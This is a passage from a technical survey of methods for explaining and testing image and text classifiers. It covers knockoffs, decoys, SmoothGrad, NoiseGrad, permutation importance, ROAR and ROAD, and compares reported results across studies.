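Scores also varied widely between digits, which the average does not show. At the lowest cut-off, knockoffs scored best only for 0, 3 and 8, and the generative model scored best for six of the other seven digits. Popescu and colleagues suggest that the knockoff of a 0, 3 or 8 often looks like another of these three, so the filling shows which strokes would turn one into the other. When the knockoff was a typical example of the same digit, the explanation failed because replacing pixels made little difference.

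To save computation, Popescu and colleagues made one knockoff image per digit and used it at every step. The optimiser therefore doesn't average over knockoffs. The mask describes how the image differs from a single draw, and another draw might give a different explanation. The method doesn't bound the FDR, because it never compares a feature's importance with that of its knockoff. Popescu and colleagues checked how similar the images were after random replacement and whether the classifier still recognised them, and rejected one generator because it had overfitted, but they didn't test the swap property.

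### Decoys that leave the activations unchanged

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *DANCE*, took the idea of a swap from knockoffs but applied it to the network instead of the data. A decoy is an altered image that produces nearly the same activations as the original in a chosen layer $\ell$. For a given set of small patches, an optimiser looks for the largest change that satisfies

$$\lVert F_\ell(\tilde{x}) - F_\ell(x) \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

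where $F_\ell$ gives the activations of that layer. It makes one decoy by raising pixel values and another by lowering them. The method then computes an ordinary gradient map for every decoy, and a pixel's score is the difference between its highest and lowest values across the maps:

$$Z_i = \max_k E(\tilde{x}^k)_i - \min_k E(\tilde{x}^k)_i$$

Taking the range has the opposite effect to averaging. For the function with the ripple, the average slope over several ripples is 1, but the range is 5, almost all of it from the ripple. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every decoy, so every feature scores zero, however large its weight. Lu and colleagues prove that the score depends mainly on second derivatives, which describe how the effect of one pixel changes with its neighbours. They present this as an advantage because it captures edges and textures, and say the method is designed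 for nonlinear models.

Lu and colleagues measured fidelity by keeping the 20% of features with the highest scores, setting the rest to zero and taking the negative logarithm of the class probability. Decoys improved this measure for three kinds of gradient map, including SmoothGrad, on both photographs and sentences from film reviews. Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the decoys with noisy or constant images and, in a separate control, replacing the range with the mean. The full method did best, so its advantage doesn't come just from perturbing the input.

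Three attacks that alter an image to distort its explanation had less effect on the decoy scores than on the ordinary maps. This is evidence that the decoy scores are stable, but not that they are faithful, since a map that never changed would also be stable. The method does not bound false discoveries, though Lu and colleagues mention FDR control with decoys as future work.

### Averaging explanations over noisy inputs or weights

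SmoothGrad, from 2017, doesn't optimise a mask at all. It adds noise to the input several times, computes an explanation for each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + \xi_i,\, f), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the explanation $E$ is the gradient, this average estimates the gradient of the smoothed function. Both lessons from the ripple example therefore apply, but no optimiser is involved that could push the mask towards an artefact. The equivalence fails for maps that show only the size of the gradient, not its sign. In the ripple example, the average size of the slope is 1.72 rather than 1, so part of the ripple remains however many copies the analyst averages.

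*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise to the network's weights instead. It multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1, computes an explanation with the altered network, repeats this with new random numbers and averages the explanations. The paper also proposes FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the input and the weights.

They recommend adding enough noise to the weights to remove about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance. For example, a classifier with ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 86% should fall to about 82%. SmoothGrad usually adds noise equal to 10% to 20% of the signal, which they found was enough to move many inputs across the decision boundary. They suspect that the improvement comes partly from smoothing and partly from the steep part of the function near this boundary, but say that nobody understands the mechanism well.

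They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. The backgrounds were unrelated to the digits, so the evidence for each class should lie in the digit. In this table, localisation measures how many of the top-ranked pixels lie on the object, and sensitivity measures how much a small change in the input alters the map.

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
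|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 0.732 | 0.341 ± 0.155 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 ± 0.160 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 ± 0.154 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 ± 0.147 | 0.015 |

The noise made the maps much more stable and placed them better on the digit. Faithfulness improved much less. Even FusionGrad raised it by only 0.028, less than a fifth of the spread. The maps also became less sparse, distributing importance over more pixels.

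NoiseGrad can also make an explanation less faithful because it averages over altered networks, each of which is a different model that sometimes makes different predictions. This hardly matters if the networks agree, but if the original relies on a feature that most of the altered versions ignore, the average will understate that feature's importance.

### Better output scores, different activations

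Most of these tests measure only the network's output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) asked what happens when an optimiser improves such a score as far as it can. They used the insertion score, the average class probability as an image's highest-ranked pixels are restored. They fitted masks for five shares of the image between 10% and 90%, filled the removed pixels with a single randomly chosen colour, and summed the masks to rank the pixels.

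They then measured how far the masked images changed the activations in the network's last convolutional layer. In a second version of the method, they blocked changes to the mask that would push activations away from their original values. At each convolutional layer, they set the corresponding parts of the gradient to zero before passing it back towards the mask. A looser version blocks only changes that would switch on units that were inactive for the original image. These are the results for VGG-16 on photographs:

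| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Squared change in activations | Cosine similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted mask, no constraint | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.619 | 0.344 |
| Fitted mask, inactive units stay off | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.629 | 0.658 |
| Fitted mask, activations held near original | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.119 | 0.573 | 0.640 |
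| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.862 | 0.491 |
| Gradient alone | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.984 | 0.370 |

The unconstrained mask had by far the best insertion score, but it also caused by far the largest change in activations. The network gave the right answer with high confidence, but its internal state was very different from the one the original image produced. The unconstrained mask did worst of these methods on deletion, which measures the class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

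Another test used entirely black images, for which a method should return no explanation. The unconstrained method returned one for 93% to 98% of them, depending on the network. This happens because a mask that mixes a black image with a coloured one can draw a picture that the network recognises. A random fill colour didn't prevent it. With either of the two constraints in the table, the method returned an explanation for at most 0.4% of the images.

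Early deviations seem to grow as they pass through the network. When Zhang and Mcmillan applied the stricter constraint only to the first 16 layers, the squared change in the final activations was 0.559, almost as low as with the constraint on every layer. Applying it only to the later layers gave 0.717.

The constrained masks were bound to do well on activations because the constraint protects them. The black-image test isn't fully independent of the constraint either, because a black image activates few units, and a rule against switching on inactive units makes it hard for a mask to draw anything. Zhang and Mcmillan call preserving activations a proxy for using the same computation. Some activations will unavoidably change, because removing part of an image should switch off the units that respond to it. Their experiments cover only convolutional networks. They leave transformers to later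 work and suggest comparing attention patterns there instead.

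## Inputs unlike the data: permutation importance and tests of faithfulness

An optimiser that fits a mask can exploit a network's odd responses to altered inputs. Permutation importance uses no optimiser, but when features are correlated, it still depends on the model's predictions for rows unlike its training data.

If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and they differ by more than three times that in only 0.3% of rows. Shuffling one column raises the standard deviation to 1.41, and 34% of rows then exceed the same limit. About a third of the predictions made on the shuffled data to compute the importance score are therefore extrapolations.

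### Forests, networks and straight lines

Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated the consequences in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, which they later revised with Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. The outcome variable was a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two features were correlated, at 0.9.

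With a linear regression, permutation importance ranked the features by their weights. With a random forest or a small neural network, it ranked the correlated pair above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

For a linear regression with squared error, the expected score of feature $j$ is

$$2\hat{\beta}_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

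where $\hat{\beta}_j$ is the fitted weight and $\bar{x}_j$ the column's average. No other feature appears in the formula. A straight line continues in the same direction outside the data, so the correlation does no harm.

Forests, by contrast, can give an irrelevant feature a positive score. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, with an irrelevant $x_2$ correlated with it at 0.9. The training rows lie along the diagonal of a square, leaving two corners empty. Each tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each one. Every rectangle must contain some training rows, so one that covers the corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ may extend to rows where both are low. The tree then predicts a low outcome in that corner, where the true outcome is high. Shuffling $x_2$ moves rows into the empty corners and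 changes their predictions, which gives $x_2$ its positive score. Neural networks have no such systematic bias in the corners, but their predictions there vary much more from one network to the next.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation. Correlation again inflated the correlated pair's scores for the forest, but it barely changed the scores for the neural network. The network explained about 99% of the outcome's variance, so it had probably learned something close to the true linear relationship. The distortion therefore depends on the model as well as on the correlation.

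### Conditional draws and retraining

Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives to permutation importance: replacing the feature with conditional draws, dropping it and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and retraining with conditional draws. All four ranked the features in nearly the same order and gave the correlated pair lower scores than permutation importance did. In a linear model, these scores depend only on the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. For two standard normal features correlated at 0.9, that part is 19% of the variance, so the score falls to about a fifth even though the feature's weight is the same.

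Since near-copies can hide each other's importance in this way, Hooker and Mentch suggest removing pairs of features jointly and retraining.

They also used hourly bicycle rental records to compare ordinary permutation with shuffling a column and retraining the model. Temperature ranked high under permutation but low after retraining. Extrapolation may have inflated its score, or other columns may carry most of the same information. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

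Borgonovo and colleagues avoid retraining. They convert each column to normal scores, predict each feature's score from the other features and shuffle only the prediction errors. Suppose a row has scores of 1.2 and 1.5 on two features correlated at 0.9. The predicted score for the first feature is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the error is −0.15. If shuffling replaces that error with 0.4 from another row, the first score becomes 1.75, still close to the second. The method then converts the new score back to the original scale. If the normal scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones.

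On house prices in Boston, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features gave the following scores:

| Replacement | Share of land zoned for large plots |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted shuffling | about 220 |
| Gaussian knockoffs | 54 |
| Shuffled prediction errors | about 0.72 |

The prices have a variance of only 84, so after unrestricted shuffling the model predicted far worse than a constant would. The linear theorem doesn't rule this out, because the interaction terms multiply features together and can become huge for unrealistic combinations. SHAP had the same problem. For a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, it attributed 448 thousand to the property tax rate, after averaging over predictions that included one of about −1,000 thousand. The random forest's scores changed much less, since a forest averages observed prices and so can't predict outside their range.

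Borgonovo and colleagues list knockoffs among the methods that force models to extrapolate, and Gaussian knockoffs gave a score 75 times that of the shuffled errors. Valid knockoffs can't explain this gap, because for a model that predicts almost perfectly, they give at most twice the score of exact conditional draws. This limit holds because the predictions with the real value and with the knockoff have the same distribution given the other features. So at least one of the two methods probably misjudged how the features depend on one another. Extrapolation is a problem when knockoffs replace feature values in a trained model, but in the knockoff filter the learner trains on the knockoffs, so they aren't unfamiliar inputs.

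### When marginal draws answer the question

An analyst who wants to know what the model computes can still defend marginal replacement. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in the prediction under marginal replacement is zero only if the model ignores the feature. Under conditional replacement, the change can be zero even when the model uses the feature, as in the example of the surveyor's area.

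In the example with an irrelevant $x_2$, the forest does respond to that feature in the empty corners, so a positive score is correct about the forest even though $x_2$ is irrelevant in the data. A bank may care about that response if an applicant can mistype or falsify one field. For ordinary applications, the size of the score means little because it can come mostly from rows that never occur.

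One compromise is to change each value only slightly. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a score that moves each value to the ends of a narrow interval around it and averages the squared slope of the prediction. In the ten-feature simulation, this score gave the correlated pair the same importance as the other features with a weight of 1. A related score that uses the size of the change instead of the slope was far from the correct values. Hooker and Mentch point out that purely local measures miss a threshold that lies away from the observed rows, even if crossing it would change the prediction greatly.

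### Insertion and deletion scores

Tests of faithfulness replace features too, so they can fail for the same reason. The insertion and deletion scores in Zhang and Mcmillan's experiments average the class probability while features are restored or replaced, most important first. With $d$ features and $p_c$ the probability of the predicted class $c$,

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_c(\text{top } i \text{ kept}), \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_c(\text{top } i \text{ replaced})$$

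Suppose an image has four patches. Restoring them one by one gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, and replacing them one by one gives 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The insertion score is the average of the first four, 0.69, and the deletion score is the average of the last four, 0.26. A good explanation should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, and some researchers report the difference, here 0.43. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores for text, are based on the same comparisons, but only for sets of words of a few chosen sizes.

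The probability may fall because evidence was removed or because the altered input is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this distinction makes no sense for a single trained model, since the features changed and so did its prediction. They object instead that the scores may not reflect what readers expect. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with BERT's mask symbol. The symbol never occurred in this training, so the prediction for it depends largely on BERT's earlier training and on the random seed. The score therefore partly reflects that earlier training and the seed, while readers expect it to reflect what the model learned about words.

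Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen words. Blocking the model's attention to those words, or inserting the mask symbol, reduced accuracy least. Averaging over replacements proposed by a language model often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method, which is surprising because such text should look the most realistic. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the input is, but a plausible replacement can also lower accuracy by changing the text's meaning, since a good classifier *should* change its answer if "dull" replaces "superb".

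### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The analyst removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network learns from images with gaps, the test images resemble its training data. The benchmark repeated the training five times for each method and each share of removed pixels. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the removal reached informative features.

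If accuracy falls, the removed features carried information that the others couldn't replace. The explanation may still be right if accuracy doesn't fall. In the rent example, a model retrained without the surveyor's area can use the seller's figure and do nearly as well, so ROAR may show no loss until every copy of the information is gone.

ROAR can also give a good explanation a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task with an object on either the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test blanks it out. The retrained network can then find the answer from the position of the blank, so accuracy doesn't fall. This is the same kind of leak as between a selector and a predictor, except that nobody trained the explanation to leak.

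They separate the information from the pixels and from the mask as follows:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the image after removal, $C$ the class, $M$ the mask, and $I$ the mutual information. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values when the mask is known, and the second is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The third term subtracts whatever the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If a fixed colour fills the gaps, the mask can be worked out from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing is subtracted from the information leaked by the mask's shape.

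The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy for some explanations, compared with 85% for full images.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes missing pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those directly beside, above or below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that exactly match the average of their neighbours.

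They checked whether different versions of the test ranked eight explanation methods in the same order. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
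| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining hardly changed the order once the gaps were less visible, ROAD omits it and takes about 1% of the time.

Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry explanations. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, so a better score after blurring must have another cause. A likely one is the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10. If a sharp map leads the test to remove scattered pixels, their neighbours still carry most of the same information. A blurred map tends to remove whole patches, which takes away more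 information whether or not the network relied on those patches.

### Negative scores and keeping features

Several popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings in ROAR. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this result to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with negative scores, which count against the class, stay in the image even though they may outline the object clearly.

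Such pixels can even support the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives two classes equal scores, and a feature then adds 1 to the correct class's score and 2 to the other class's score. The probability of the correct class falls from 50% to 27%, so the feature gets a negative importance. A network retrained on images that still contain the feature can learn to use it as evidence.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels, instead of removing them, and retraining on those. A version that adjusts only the network's final layer is 100 times as fast with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. In the original ROAR test, all three gradient methods did worse than random on three small image data sets when 90% of the pixels were removed. In the new tests, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one,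 always came first.

They count this as a success because theory led them to expect it, but a test of explanation methods needs better support than agreement with an expected ranking. When pixels are kept, the shape of the mask can still reveal the class, but this leak now raises the explanation's score instead of lowering it.

On a larger image transformer, Integrated Gradients did little better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may cancel along the straight path. If the output is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features an importance of zero, although changing either alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the line where the two features are equal, and the noisy version of Integrated Gradients did much better.

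### Models trained to accept missing words

A model trained on incomplete inputs from the start does not need retraining for the test. Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

They then compared ways of choosing the important words, each limited to about 1,000 runs of the model. Random search draws random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. Local search repeatedly changes a set and keeps any change that improves the score. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions on altered texts. The scores below are in percentage points and cover two datasets. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a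 passage.

| Data and method | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI, local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
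| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ, local search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Scores were often better for the ordinary model. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make the scores easier to optimise, because it is easier to find a few words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Part of the difference may arise simply because a model that has learned to work with fragments should stay more confident when words are missing, which lowers comprehensiveness even for a perfect explanation.

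Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, vary the amount of missing text more widely. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. Across 16 data sets, this didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts. They also compared the model's activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The masked test texts often showed signs of being unfamiliar inputs after ordinary training, but mostly didn't after the new training. This check can detect a mismatch but can't prove there is none.

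This approach tests the model that people will use, whereas ROAR tests a replacement. But the developer has to train that model on inputs with gaps from the start, so the test can't show whether the explanations of an ordinary model already in use are faithful.

### Optimising the score itself

When a faithfulness test takes little compute, an analyst can search for the explanation that scores best on it. Madsen and colleagues searched for the order of masking words that damages the prediction most. On sentences from film reviews, the search beat random order by 56.4 points, compared with 12.2 for an ordinary gradient score.

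The result was 187% of their theoretical optimum, which assumes that the best explanation immediately reduces the model's accuracy to its level with no words at all. The search can do better by masking only the words that support the correct label. In a positive review that calls the acting superb and the plot dull, masking "superb" leaves "dull", and the model predicts the wrong label with confidence. The word does affect the prediction, but a search can score this high by finding only the words that favour one label, rather than all the words that matter.

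*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) applies direct optimisation to images with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network uses the activations of a fixed classifier to score and rank the pixels. In each training step, Ra-NEM adds Gumbel noise to the scores, keeps a random number of the top pixels and replaces the others with zeros, a blurred image or Gaussian noise. Training raises the probability of the class the classifier predicted from the full image.

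The method had the highest average difference between insertion and deletion scores over four classifiers, at 0.494. RISE, which averages predictions over many random masks, scored 0.422. The next table shows how the scores for one classifier changed with the replacement used in the test.

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
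| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

Møller and colleagues note that the order of the methods stays the same. But Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements, so none of these columns tests it on a new one. By their formula, the deletion curve also removes the *least* important pixels first, unlike the usual one defined above. If both curves used the same replacement, the deletion curve would be one minus the insertion curve in reverse, so it adds only a second choice of replacement.

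On VGG16, Ra-NEM came only fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes marks the wrong area because it predicts a ranking in one step instead of optimising it for each new image. Even a method trained on the score can therefore fall well short of the best achievable value, and part of the difference between methods reflects how well they search. The text experiments support this, since random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

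Zhang and Mcmillan's experiments showed that a high insertion score doesn't mean that a classifier reaches its answer in the same way as it does on the original image. If a method was trained on a score, that score measures how well the training worked, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from a different test.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check faithfulness is to use a task built so that the right answer is known. Researchers can generate all the data themselves, or they can take real texts, add a word that always appears with one label, and see whether an explanation finds it. Madsen and colleagues describe both approaches and their main limitation, which is that success on an artificial task doesn't carry over to the model an analyst wants to explain. A study that planted such words found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task.

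"The right answer" also depends on the question. In the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch took the weights as the truth, so the correlated pair should tie with the three other features that have a weight of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues took the scores under conditional replacement:

| Features | Weight | Correct conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| The correlated pair | 1 | 0.033 |
| Three independent features | 1 | 0.176 |
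| One independent feature | 0.5 | 0.044 |

By this standard, each of the correlated features should rank *below* a feature with half its weight. (The independent features' scores shouldn't depend on the correlation at all, yet they are about 5% higher here than in the same calculation without it, so even these reference values contain some numerical error.)

Such tests also measure recovery accuracy, so if the forest responded to an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation of it would fail them. Researchers can confirm that a model relies on a planted word by swapping the word and checking that the prediction changes, but the importance of all the other words remains unknown. A single strong cue is also easier to find than evidence spread over many features.

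Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the model by hand, as with the rent formula, so that they know exactly what it computes. But such a model lacks the odd reactions to unfamiliar inputs that make trained networks hard to test.
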